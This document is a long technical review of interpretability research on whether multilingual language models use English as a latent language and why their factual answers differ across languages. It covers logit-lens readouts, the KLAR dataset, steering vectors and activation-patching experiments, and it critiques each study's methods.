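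A later study by the same group, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding with more languages. It tested eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Models trained mostly on English first and on their specialist language later still favoured English in most cases. Models trained on a balanced mix from the start relied mainly on their specialist language. The French model Lucie-7B was an exception because it sometimes gave English words a higher probability, but its results are hard to interpret because French and English share many words.

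Wu and colleagues also compared hidden states directly, avoiding the weaknesses of the lens. They used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at the last token. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, whose training text is more balanced and whose readouts showed no clear latent language. Hidden states can therefore be similar across languages even if the lens can't decode them into a word in any language.

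English words also appear when the input isn't in a human language. After a comma in a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers of Llama-2 gave "and" a higher probability than the actual next token. In sums written in digits, Llama-3 gave the English number word about the same probability as the numeral until around layer 25. It seems more likely that "and" is the closest word to a state that represents "another item follows" than that the models translate a Python list into English to continue it. The English words that appear when the input is French or Chinese could have the same explanation.

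### Can the latent language cause wrong answers?

The 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues gives an example closer to the problem of inconsistent facts. They asked the three models in Japanese which month the school year begins in Japan. The correct answer is April. Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, and April appeared only in the later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in just one layer, and in LLM-jp it did not stand out. The researchers conclude that knowledge from the dominant language influences the model's predictions.

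This result comes from only one question and has another possible explanation. School starts in September in many countries, so the middle layers may have held a typical answer until the model took "Japan" into account. That could happen in English too, so asking the same question in English would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Zhong and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with 49 questions whose answers differ by country, such as the name of the highest mountain. They replaced the country's name with "our country" and asked in the language the model specialises in. In the middle layers, English-centred models tended towards American answers, such as the Mississippi for the longest river. But a model that answers this way may know Japan's longest river and take "our country" to mean the United States, so the test is better evidence of cultural bias than of a failure to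 recall facts.

The 2024 study also examined conversion into the prompt language. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, the researchers took Swallow's hidden state after layer 40, the last layer, and subtracted the state after layer 26, where English was prominent. They averaged these differences. Adding the average to a state from layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese. Most of the change was in a small number of the state's 5,120 dimensions. This suggests that conversion makes a similar change whatever the word, at least in this model. However, the average also includes everything else the last 14 layers do in a translation prompt, so it doesn't isolate the change of language.

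### Longer texts: nouns and verbs

The tasks so far ask for one obvious word, mostly a noun. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) let four models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat. "Water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in its middle layers before the model wrote them in French, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

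To measure this, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o judged whether any of the English words that the lens had found in the model's layers was an exact translation or a close synonym. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand. Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the layers, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, a model Cohere designed for 23 languages.

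This limits the claim that models work in English, although the difference between word classes may partly result from how it is measured. The French noun "lac" has an obvious English equivalent, whereas "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the". Words spelled the same in both languages can have the opposite effect and make English seem more common than it is. If the lens shows "water" before a model writes the Dutch word "water", we can't tell whether it is English or Dutch. With dozens of layers to search, some matches will also occur by chance, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates.

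| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order matches the number of languages in training, and Aya-23 is the only one of the four with Mandarin among its main languages. Schut and colleagues also consider model size as an explanation, since they found more English in Gemma and Mixtral than in Llama. But Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and shows the least English, so training data seems to explain the order better.

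### Steering with English vectors

The lens only reads hidden states, so the English words it finds could be a by-product that the model never uses. Steering tests this by changing the states. Schut and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for sentences about one topic, such as love, and those for sentences about a contrasting topic, such as hate. They added this vector v to the model's states while it generated text: h ← h + γv, where γ sets the strength. A second vector pushed the model towards writing in the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the output didn't become repetitive or nonsensical.

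Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work equally well if the concept space were universal, and conclude that the models choose these words in a space centred on English.

The results from Wu and colleagues favour English less clearly. They steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, using the difference between the hidden states for "good" and "bad". English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the language of the text. They also steered sums with English number words. Adding the difference between the states for "two" and "three" while the model completed "4=1+" made it write "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3". At the best steering strength, this worked in over 90% of sums. The model uses directions that researchers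 can find with English words, even when it writes only digits.

English vectors could have an advantage even if the concept space isn't English. The models have seen far more English, so their English states may represent a topic more accurately. In Llama-3.1, the target words in the study by Schut and colleagues also average fewer tokens in English (1.39) than in French (2.03) or German (2.12). A vector from a French sentence could then be a noisier version of the same shared concept. This fits the study's finding that topic vectors from different languages were very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8. Adding a language vector increased the similarity, so the remaining difference was partly due to language.

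### Capital cities in four models

Schut and colleagues also tested facts directly, using prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their translations. They repeated the noise-and-restore experiment that Meng and colleagues had developed for English. In all four models, restoring hidden states had an effect in similar layers whatever the language. One group of effects appeared in the middle layers at the name of the country, and another later, probably when the model recalled the capital. This rules out the possibility that each language's facts are stored in a completely different part of the network. But a layer contains so many parameters that two languages could still use different ones within it.

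In another test, they mixed the hidden states from two languages in varying proportions:

h = α h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) h(English prompt)

If both states combine a shared representation of Ottawa with a separate component for the language, any mixture of them should still produce Ottawa, and only the language of the answer should change. This is roughly what happened. For most models, accuracy with mixed states was between the accuracies for the two languages. All four models were most likely to answer in English. After English, Gemma-2 was most likely to answer in German, then French, then Dutch. Mixtral was about equally likely to answer in German and French, and least likely to answer in Dutch.

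The researchers conclude that languages probably share a representation of each fact. That is plausible for the hidden states, but the test can't show that the model stores each fact only once. If a model looked up Ottawa separately in Dutch and in English, both states could still contain the same answer by the time the researchers mixed them. The preference for English may also have nothing to do with how the model recalls the capital, since it could arise in the late layers that choose the output word.

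### Evidence from newer models

Other researchers doubt that models think in English at all. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that models sometimes do better on a task in another language than in English. They propose that models gradually develop a small set of parameters that is not specific to any language.

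In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek had built the models from Qwen2.5, and they ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave them school mathematics problems in 11 languages and cut the written reasoning short. In English, French and Chinese, the 32B model solved about 20% of the problems on its first attempt with no written reasoning. Some of this was memory, because when the researchers changed a number in problems that the models had solved this way, the models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases.

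One study of Qwen used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers and found very similar curves in all languages. It describes this as a shared process centred on English. But the answers are numerals, which look the same in every language, so the logit lens could not have revealed an English stage. The claim about English therefore depends on a comparison of hidden states, in which German, Chinese and other languages with plenty of training text were closer to English than Swahili or Telugu were. The same result would appear if the well-represented languages were all close to one another, with none at the centre. Qwen's training text also includes a lot of Chinese, so repeating the comparison with Chinese as the reference language would be a useful check.

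## Readouts during factual recall: where right and wrong answers part

To explain inconsistent answers, researchers have to compare what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong with what happens when it gets one right. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-2 and BLOOM. They concluded that the models fail mainly because they reach the right answer in the middle layers but then lose it while converting it into a word of the prompt language. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used the same method on a newer Llama model, but in most of the errors they examined, the right answer had not appeared in the middle layers.

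### The KLAR dataset

A model predicts the next token, so a prompt that tests recall has to stop just before the answer. Many sentences in the dataset by Qi and colleagues have the answer in the middle, so Wang and colleagues used its facts to build KLAR, whose prompts look like "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". KLAR has 2,619 facts covering 20 relations in 17 languages. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions in English and translated them. Wang and colleagues checked the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and the others by translating them back. They left out relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another.

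They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of these languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. English makes up 31.3% of BLOOM's training text, a much smaller share than in Llama-2's. They graded the whole answer because a wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one, as when BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif in 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica).

Wang and colleagues found that the facts Llama-2 got right in English and in French overlapped by 87%, but the overlap between English and Chinese was only 62%. Llama-2 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly in English and 53.9% in Chinese, so the English-Chinese overlap could not be much higher than 53.9/81.4 = 66%. The measured value is close to this limit, which means that almost all of the inconsistency comes from facts that Llama-2 could recall in English but not in Chinese.

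### Relation, answer, language

Wang and colleagues first looked at questions that the models answered correctly. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt and tracked two words through the layers: the correct answer in the prompt language and its English equivalent. In Llama-2, both words ranked far down the vocabulary until about layer 12, then rose together. Around layer 28 of 32, the English word fell back while the word in the prompt language continued to the top. BLOOM showed the same pattern, with both words rising at about layer 15 and diverging at about layer 19 of 24.

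They also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of prompts in two languages. For the same fact, the average similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. Some of this similarity is unrelated to the facts, because every prompt ends with "The answer is:" and the last token is usually a colon. In Llama-2, the similarity was high even in the first layers, except between English and Japanese or Chinese, which use a different colon character.

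To find out what else the states had in common, the researchers compared three kinds of pairs:

| Pair of prompts in two languages | Example | Similarity drops in Llama-2 | Similarity drops in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different relations | Capital of Canada, official language of Spain | About layer 9 | About layer 9 |
| Same relation, different answers | Capital of Canada, capital of Spain | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
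| Same fact | Capital of Canada in both | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

The colon affects all three kinds of pairs, so the differences in similarity between them are more informative than the similarity of any one kind. After about layer 9, the hidden state reflects which relation the prompt asks about, in a form that two languages share. From layer 12 in Llama-2, it also reflects the particular fact, still in a shared form. The hidden states for the two languages diverge only after layer 28. This order agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of recall in English, in which relation propagation comes before answer extraction.

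The drop at layer 12 could mean that information about the country, rather than the answer, has reached the last token, because Canada and Spain differ as subjects as well as in their capitals. Comparing two countries with the same official language would separate the subject from the answer. For now, the answer is the more likely explanation, because the correct word begins to rise in rank at the same layers.

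BLOOM's middle layers are also hard to reconcile with a lexical English pivot. The researchers took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer and used the language identifier fastText to classify them. Given Chinese prompts, Llama-2 produced mostly English tokens in its middle and upper layers, whereas BLOOM produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other Latin-alphabet languages. Each model's mixture changed little with the prompt language. The exact proportions are unreliable because many tokens belong to several languages. But BLOOM goes through the same stages as Llama-2, and there is no single language it could be translating the question into. That fits a shared concept space whose nearest words depend on the training text.

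### From Ottawa to Toronto

If the Canada example follows Llama-2's average layer numbers, the state at the last token reflects by about layer 9 that the question asks for a capital. From layer 12, "Ottawa" rises in the logit lens. From layer 28, the model should translate "Ottawa" into 渥太华, but 多伦多 (Toronto) overtakes it. Wang and colleagues use this example in a diagram to illustrate their explanation. The individual rank curves they publish are for similar questions, such as the capital of West Germany in Chinese, of Texas in Korean and of Arizona in Japanese. In these, the correct English answer often ranked first in the middle to upper layers before a wrong word in the prompt language passed it. The curves averaged over all the errors they studied had the same shape.

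"Conversion failure" may not be the best name for this. A model that merely translated badly would produce a misspelled or unusual name for Ottawa, but Toronto is a different city, so something must have favoured it. The last layers may add an association between 加拿大 (Canada) and 多伦多 (Toronto) that Llama-2 learned from Chinese text. Or Toronto may already have been a close second in the middle layers, and won because its Chinese name is more common. The published curves track the wrong answer only in the prompt language. A curve for the English word "Toronto" would help decide between these explanations, since it should stay low in the middle layers if the mistake starts in the last layers.

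Wang and colleagues studied facts that the model answered correctly in English and incorrectly in another language. This is a sensible way to study inconsistency, but it leaves out facts that the model can't recall in any language, and it makes the correct English word more likely to appear in the middle layers. We also can't tell from average ranks how many errors follow the pattern. The curves are good evidence that the model can lose a right answer in its late layers, but not that this is the usual reason for a wrong one.

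### Counting the two types of failure

Lu and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model that Meta released in 2024. Their dataset has 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, which gives 2,862 triples. OpenAI's o1 model generated the facts and prompts, and the researchers checked them by hand. The facts cover ten relations, including currencies, religions, musicians' instruments and the classification of animals. The prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The main religion in Thailand is".

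When Llama-3.2-3B answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21. The Japanese word replaced it only in the final layers. Across the five languages other than English, the model answered 508 of 2,385 prompts correctly (21.3%). Of the 1,877 errors, 407 (21.7%) had the correct English answer in first place at layer 21, and the other 1,470 (78.3%) did not. By this count, most errors occur before the model converts the English answer into the prompt's language.

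The result depends heavily on the layer, however. Lu and colleagues also give the counts for neighbouring layers, from which the shares below follow:

| Layer | Errors with the correct English answer in first place | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 225 | 12.0% |
| 21 | 407 | 21.7% |
| 23 | 445 | 23.7% |
| 25 | 462 | 24.6% |
| 26 | 957 | 51.0% |
| 27 | 813 | 43.3% |

The share doubles between layers 25 and 26. If the layers count from zero, as is usual, layer 27 is the last one, and its top token is what the model writes. So in 43% of the errors, the model seems to have written the English answer or part of it. It may really have done so, since *PolyFact* (2026) reports that OLMo-2, an open model, also often gives the right answer in English when the prompt is in another language with the Latin alphabet. But the matching rule could also be responsible, because Lu and colleagues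 accepted any token that forms part of the English answer, and a single letter can match by accident. The 21.7% figure is therefore best read as the result for one layer, not as the share of errors due to conversion.

For 123 of the 508 correct answers, about a quarter, the English answer did not rank first at layer 21. Either the lens missed it, or the model can answer without passing through a state whose nearest word is the English one.

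English prompts can serve as a baseline for how often the model loses a correct answer when no change of language is involved, although Lu and colleagues don't use them this way. On their test set, about half of the data, a correct answer at layer 21 stayed correct until the end in 81.3% of English cases and was lost in the other 18.7%. For French, 72.4% stayed correct, so most of what looks like failed conversion from English into French may be ordinary instability in the late layers. The rates for Japanese (34.5%) and Chinese (0%) are much lower, so the change of language is more likely to matter there.

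### Why the answer does not appear

For the larger group of errors, Lu and colleagues looked for the step where recall fails. In the Thailand example, "religion" should rank first in the logit lens at the last token position before "Buddhism" replaces it, which would indicate that relation propagation has worked. At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first for 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in other languages. The correct English answer also appeared less often when the prompt was in another language. The relation count includes English synonyms, such as "faith" for "religion", but it could miss a hidden state that is closest to the Japanese word for religion. The difference of 11 percentage points may therefore partly reflect language rather than weaker propagation.

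The researchers also blocked the last token's attention to the subject and the relation. This did the most damage in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts, so information seems to travel through the same layers in all six languages. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can bring in different information. For each relation, the researchers identified the five heads that contributed most to correct English answers and switched them off during prompts in other languages. Accuracy fell sharply on prompts that the model had answered correctly, but on prompts it had answered wrongly, the scores of the chosen word and the correct one barely changed.

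This supports the idea that languages share part of the recall mechanism better than the readouts do. Lu and colleagues also infer that in failed cases the model does not activate these heads enough. That is possible, but the heads could equally be working normally with nothing useful to extract, for example because subject enrichment never produced the right attributes from a musician's Korean name. The researchers leave open what happens in the early layers because the logit lens is unreliable there.

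Some failures probably come from the wording of the prompts. The Japanese prompt for classifying an elephant, 象は生物学的に分類される, is already a complete sentence, roughly "Elephants are biologically classified", as is the Korean version. A full stop is a natural continuation of both, but it counts as a failure to recall that an elephant is a mammal. About a tenth of the facts are animal classifications.

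### Why the two diagnoses differ

Part of the disagreement arises because Wang and colleagues included only facts that the model could recall in English. The test results from Lu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Llama-3.2-3B was wrong on about 39% of the English prompts and about 80% of the prompts in other languages. Even if it also got every fact it missed in English wrong in the other languages, errors on facts that it could recall in English would still make up at least 80 − 39 = 41% of the non-English prompts. On about 15% of the non-English prompts, the readout at layer 21 gave the correct answer in English but the final answer was wrong. These cases could explain at most 15/41, a little over a third, of the errors on facts that the model could recall in English, so restricting the count to these facts does not by itself make conversion the main cause.

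How the two groups read the layers matters at least as much. The right word's average rank can improve greatly in the middle layers even if the word seldom ranks first. Lu and colleagues required it to rank first at one particular layer, which is a much harder test.

The prompts also differ. KLAR's "The answer is:" makes clear that the answer comes next, whereas an unfinished sentence can continue in many ways. Llama-2-7B got 53.9% of the Chinese questions in KLAR right, but Llama-3.2-3B completed only 2.4% of the Chinese sentences in the other test set correctly. The newer model is smaller and the facts are different, but it seems unlikely that it can recall so few facts in Chinese. It probably often began with something other than the expected answer. Testing both models on both datasets, with the same rule for sorting errors, would show how much each difference contributes.

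The share of errors that occur late may also depend on the task. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) argues that much poor multilingual output occurs because models fail to transfer an answer into the output language. Its evidence comes from two models that translated words from three source languages into 36 target languages. Translating a word requires understanding it but not recalling a fact, so less can go wrong before conversion. I would therefore expect late failures to be a larger share of errors in word translation than in factual recall.

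### A linear shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers lose the right answer, skipping them might save it. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layers with a linear function. Let F be the computation from layer n to the final layer N, so that h_N = F(h_n). Close to the hidden state of a particular prompt i, F is approximately linear, with a matrix of derivatives J(i) that describes how a small change in h_n changes h_N. The researchers calculated J(i) for 25 correctly answered facts per relation and took averages:

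h_N ≈ W h_n + b

W = β × mean of J(i)

b = mean of [h_N(i) − J(i) h_n(i)]

The factor β is necessary because the derivatives underestimate how much the state changes, which the researchers attribute to the rescaling inside the model. Each language has its own W and b, which are used for all relations. For a new question, the model runs as usual up to layer n. The shortcut then estimates the final state, and the output matrix turns that estimate into a word. In the Canada example, the result is 渥太华.

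The best starting points for the shortcut were layer 30 in Llama-2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. The models begin conversion at about layers 28 and 19, so the shortcut replaces only the end of that step.

| Method | Llama-2-7B accuracy | BLOOM-560M accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.47% | 43.24% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.08% | 51.67% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.88% | 28.03% |
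| Translating the top word at the shortcut's starting layer | 13.93% | 15.68% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.26% | 31.73% |

The shortcut improved accuracy in every language. It also raised the average overlap between languages from 70.4% to 75.5% in Llama-2 and from 54.2% to 60.3% in BLOOM, although overlap tends to rise with accuracy. The gains may be somewhat smaller on new facts, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best accuracy and evaluated the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to derive it.

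Comparison with the other methods may make the shortcut look better than it is. Fine-tuning appears to help Llama-2 slightly, but the separate results for the 12 languages average 68.5%, below the original model's accuracy. Google Translate handled names badly in most languages. But in Chinese, where Llama-2 was weakest, translating the question raised accuracy from 53.9% to 60.4%, almost as much as the shortcut did (61.4%).

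Translating the top word from the starting layer, which seems like a direct test of a lexical pivot, failed almost completely. This doesn't show that the right answer was missing from the hidden state. The method also reached only 43.1% for English prompts in Llama-2, compared with 81.4% for the full model, even though these answers needed no translation. Much of the loss must therefore come from taking a single token too early, when the answer may be incomplete or not yet ranked first.

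The shortcut also raised accuracy on English prompts, from 81.4% to 85.1% in Llama-2 and from 46.8% to 58.2% in BLOOM, where English gained the most of the seven languages. If the shortcut worked only by correcting a change of language, English should have gained the least, so the shortcut must also correct errors that the last layers make in any language. In BLOOM, accuracy on questions about continents rose from 18.7% to 55.7%, which suggests that the last layers were especially prone to errors on this relation.

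The shortcut's success shows that, for some wrong answers, the right one was still available shortly before the end. It is less clear why the original layers lost it. Those layers can use information from the prompt through attention, while the shortcut replaces this with an average effect. The shortcut would therefore work equally well whether the error came from a faulty translation of "Ottawa" or from a Chinese association between 加拿大 (Canada) and 多伦多 (Toronto).

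### Translation and recall vectors

Lu and colleagues left all layers in place and added a vector to the hidden state, using a different vector for each type of failure. Before designing the one for conversion, they checked whether Llama-3.2-3B could translate the answers. When given the English answer, it translated correctly 56.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for recall. But recall requires the model to find the answer as well as translate it, so a fairer comparison uses only prompts with a correct English answer in the middle layers. On the test set, the model turned 39.56% of these into a correct final answer, averaged over the five languages, which is still about 17 percentage points below its translation accuracy.

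In both tasks, the MLPs in layers 22 to 27 contributed the most, but their activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. The researchers concluded that the model has a better way to translate than the one it uses during recall. They tried to activate it with a steering vector built like those of Schut and colleagues. To compute this translation vector at a given layer, they subtracted the last token's average state over all recall prompts from its average over all translation prompts. They then added the vector to the last token's state whenever the model answered a factual prompt.

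The vector worked best at layer 21, where it raised the conversion rate from 39.56% to 67.74%. Almost half of this gain came from Chinese, which rose from 0% to 67.2%. The study's tables also list a starting value of 49.45%, which excludes Chinese. The rates with and without the vector cover slightly different prompts, because the vector also increased the number of correct English answers in the middle layers.

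For errors that occur earlier, Lu and colleagues built a recall vector from prompts with five solved examples, such as "Thailand" followed by "Buddhism", before the question. They averaged the last token's hidden state over these prompts, across all relations and languages, and added twice the average at layer 3 when the model answered without examples. The vector made relation propagation more frequent and the English answer more likely to appear. It also made the model depend on the English recall heads again, since switching them off now reduced performance.

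The test results for each vector and for both together are as follows:

| Prompt language | Original accuracy | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
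| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 percentage points from using the two vectors together. Based on the table, the gain is about 21 points for the five languages other than English. The recall vector alone provides about 19 of those 21 points, which is consistent with the finding that most errors arise before conversion.

But the vectors do not cleanly separate the two types of failure. The recall vector, which is added at layer 3, also raised the conversion rate to 61.07%, almost as high as the translation vector did. It also improved performance in English by 11 points, so part of its effect is unrelated to recalling facts in a foreign language. The translation prompts require a single word, while many of the recall prompts could continue with something other than the answer. The translation vector, which is the difference between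 their averages, therefore probably also includes an instruction to write the answer immediately.

The improvements still suggest that in many of the repaired cases, the model could already retrieve the fact from the Japanese or Chinese name. Every prompt receives the same vector, so the vector can't supply both the religion of Thailand and the currency of Brazil. It could make common answers such as "mammal" more likely, but the method also did well on relations that weren't used to build the vectors. This is evidence that missing knowledge didn't cause those errors, but not that the model has a single store of facts, because the vector could instead strengthen access to a separate Japanese store. It also doesn't show that the original errors came from too little of whatever the vector adds.

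The method carried over fairly well to other tests. On KLAR, the two vectors improved Llama-3.2-3B's results in 11 of 12 languages, with gains of 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese, but made its Catalan results worse. Qwen-2.5-3B also improved in most languages, though not in Dutch or Vietnamese. The vectors did better than a sequence of three prompts that had the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In one of these attempts, the model mistook the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* for the cathedral and gave Latin as its original language.

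Fine-tuning and putting five solved examples in the prompt both gave higher overall accuracy than the vectors. Lu and colleagues attribute the examples' advantage to the more specific information they give about the task and the language. With examples in the prompt language, the rates of relation propagation and answer extraction came close to those for English prompts. The examples show what kind of answer should follow but do not contain the fact itself, so some of the inconsistency in this dataset is probably a failure to recognise the task.

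## Patching word translations: meaning and language can be changed separately

The logit lens only reads hidden states, and steering adds a vector to them. Activation patching replaces the whole state at a position, so the later layers compute from the replacement.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. They had the model translate single words, a much simpler task than factual recall. The question also matters for factual recall, because a model that separates meaning from language could store a fact about Canada once and use it in any language.

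### Book, lemon and the order of steps

Their main model was Llama-2-7B. Each prompt contained five translated word pairs, then a sixth word without its translation. In their main example, the source prompt called for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" (book), and the target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French "citron" (lemon). Both prompts ended with the quotation mark that opens the missing word. The researchers copied the hidden state at this last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. They then measured the probabilities of the words for "book" and "lemon" in both Italian and Chinese.

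They repeated this with 200 pairs of prompts, which covered 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its synonyms in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They excluded pairs of concepts whose words begin with the same token. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the copied state seems to contain |
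|---|---|---|
| About 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither the output language nor the concept |
| About 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| About 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

For layers 12–16, the model writes Italian although the target prompt contains no Italian, so the output language must come from the copied state. The concept still comes from the target prompt, because the remaining layers can access "citron" through attention. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the state at this stage contains a function vector, which determines what operation the model performs on its input, such as "write this in Italian".

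Llama-2 therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept, although Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall. The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5 7B, perhaps because the two steps overlap more in these models.

The researchers also checked what the state contains before layer 12. They took states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, which make translation impossible. Patching in these states did no harm up to layer 11. But when they changed the quotation marks and shuffled the prompt's characters, the right answer became very unlikely. The early state at the quotation mark therefore seems to record little more than that a word should follow.

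### Independent or entangled

The first experiment never produced the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese. Its results were compatible with two hypotheses about how the model represents a concept C in a language ℓ. If meaning and language are independent, the hidden state is a sum of two parts:

z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

Here z_C represents the concept and z_ℓ the language. They lie in orthogonal subspaces, so either can change without affecting the other. The model would identify the concept from a word in any language, and its last layers would turn the concept into a word of the output language.

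If meaning and language are entangled, the model has no representation of a concept that is separate from its language. "Buch" would produce a German version of BOOK, and the model would need a separate procedure for translating German concepts into Italian. With ten languages, it would need 90 such procedures, one for each pair of different input and output languages. If meaning and language were independent, it would need only ten procedures for writing a concept, one for each output language.

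The researchers moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, to make the model produce "book" in Chinese. They replaced the state for "citron" with the state for "Buch" at one layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave a high probability to 书, the Chinese word for "book". Patches that started at later layers did not have this effect, because the end of the prompt had already received the information about "citron". So the concept can change while the output language stays the same, but both hypotheses predict this, since a German version of BOOK could also go through a German-to-Chinese procedure.

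### Averaging a concept over languages

Averaging the states for one concept over several languages gives different predictions. Dumas and colleagues used five source prompts per concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five states at the input word and patched the mean into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If meaning and language are independent, the mean is

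(1/5) Σ z(C, ℓ_i) = z_C + (1/5) Σ z_ℓi

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging the five vectors leaves the concept intact. Only the language part becomes a mixture, and this should do little damage because the model gets the output language from elsewhere in the prompt. If concept and language are entangled, the mean may not represent any concept, and no translation procedure fits an input that is part German and part Russian. The probability of the right Chinese word should then fall.

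Instead, it rose in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5 7B and Aya-23 8B. Dumas and colleagues plot the increase but give no figure for it. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not produce the same gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct a word that the model represents poorly in one language.

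This explanation implies that the formula above is too simple. If it were exactly right, there would be little reason for the mean to work better than a single state. The improvement suggests that each state also contains an error specific to that word in that language. If five such errors are unrelated and equally large, their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as each one. The result is good evidence for a large shared component, but it doesn't rule out some entanglement between meaning and language.

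The experiment also provides little evidence about the role of English. If Llama-2 first translated "Buch", 书 and the Russian "книга" into the English word "book", the states would agree and their mean would work very well. So the experiment is evidence against a different representation for each input language, but not against a pivot through English words. It is also compatible with the English-leaning concept space that Wendler and colleagues propose, since z_C can be the same for every input language and still lie closest to the English word.

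Another weakness is that Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the mean for BOOK included a state from the same Chinese word the model was supposed to write. Part of the gain could come from copying that word.

### A retest with more words

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem in a retest on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, which still left 42 combinations of input and output language for French-to-English prompts. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched.

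For most language pairs, translation from the averaged state was about as accurate as ordinary translation, or more accurate, even early in training. Copying the answer from a source prompt therefore can't explain the whole effect.

Körner and colleagues also examined the answers by hand and found that some of the gains had little to do with better translation. EuroLLM translated the French "avocat" as "avocado" before the patch and as "attorney" after it. Both are correct, but only "attorney" matched the expected answer. The model also copied the French "tour" unchanged without the patch, but wrote "tower" with it. Averaging over many languages keeps the meaning their words share, which resolves the ambiguity and discourages copying. These cases still support a shared space, since averaging could not isolate a common meaning if the states had nothing in common.

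In one control, they patched in states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If later layers need an English word, as the lexical English pivot implies, these states should work best. They did at first when the output language was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did about as well as the average over other languages, or worse. This counts only weakly against a lexical pivot, because averaging cancels errors and so gives the other states an advantage. Another control, with patches from the target prompt's own language pair, sometimes reduced accuracy, so part of the result may come from the receiving run's own prompt.

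### Separate attention heads in sentence translation

A similar division appears in the translation of whole sentences. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for translation between English and ten other languages in Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama models. Their prompts contained five example translations, which they altered in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in several languages, so the examples no longer indicated the output language. In the other, the translations were in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered.

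Fewer than 1% of the heads made a large difference, and mostly different heads repaired the two kinds of damage. For Gemma-3 12B, Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads for language with the top 5% for meaning. Of the heads in at least one group, 13% were in both, so each group shared about 23% of its heads with the other. Two random groups would share 5% on average.

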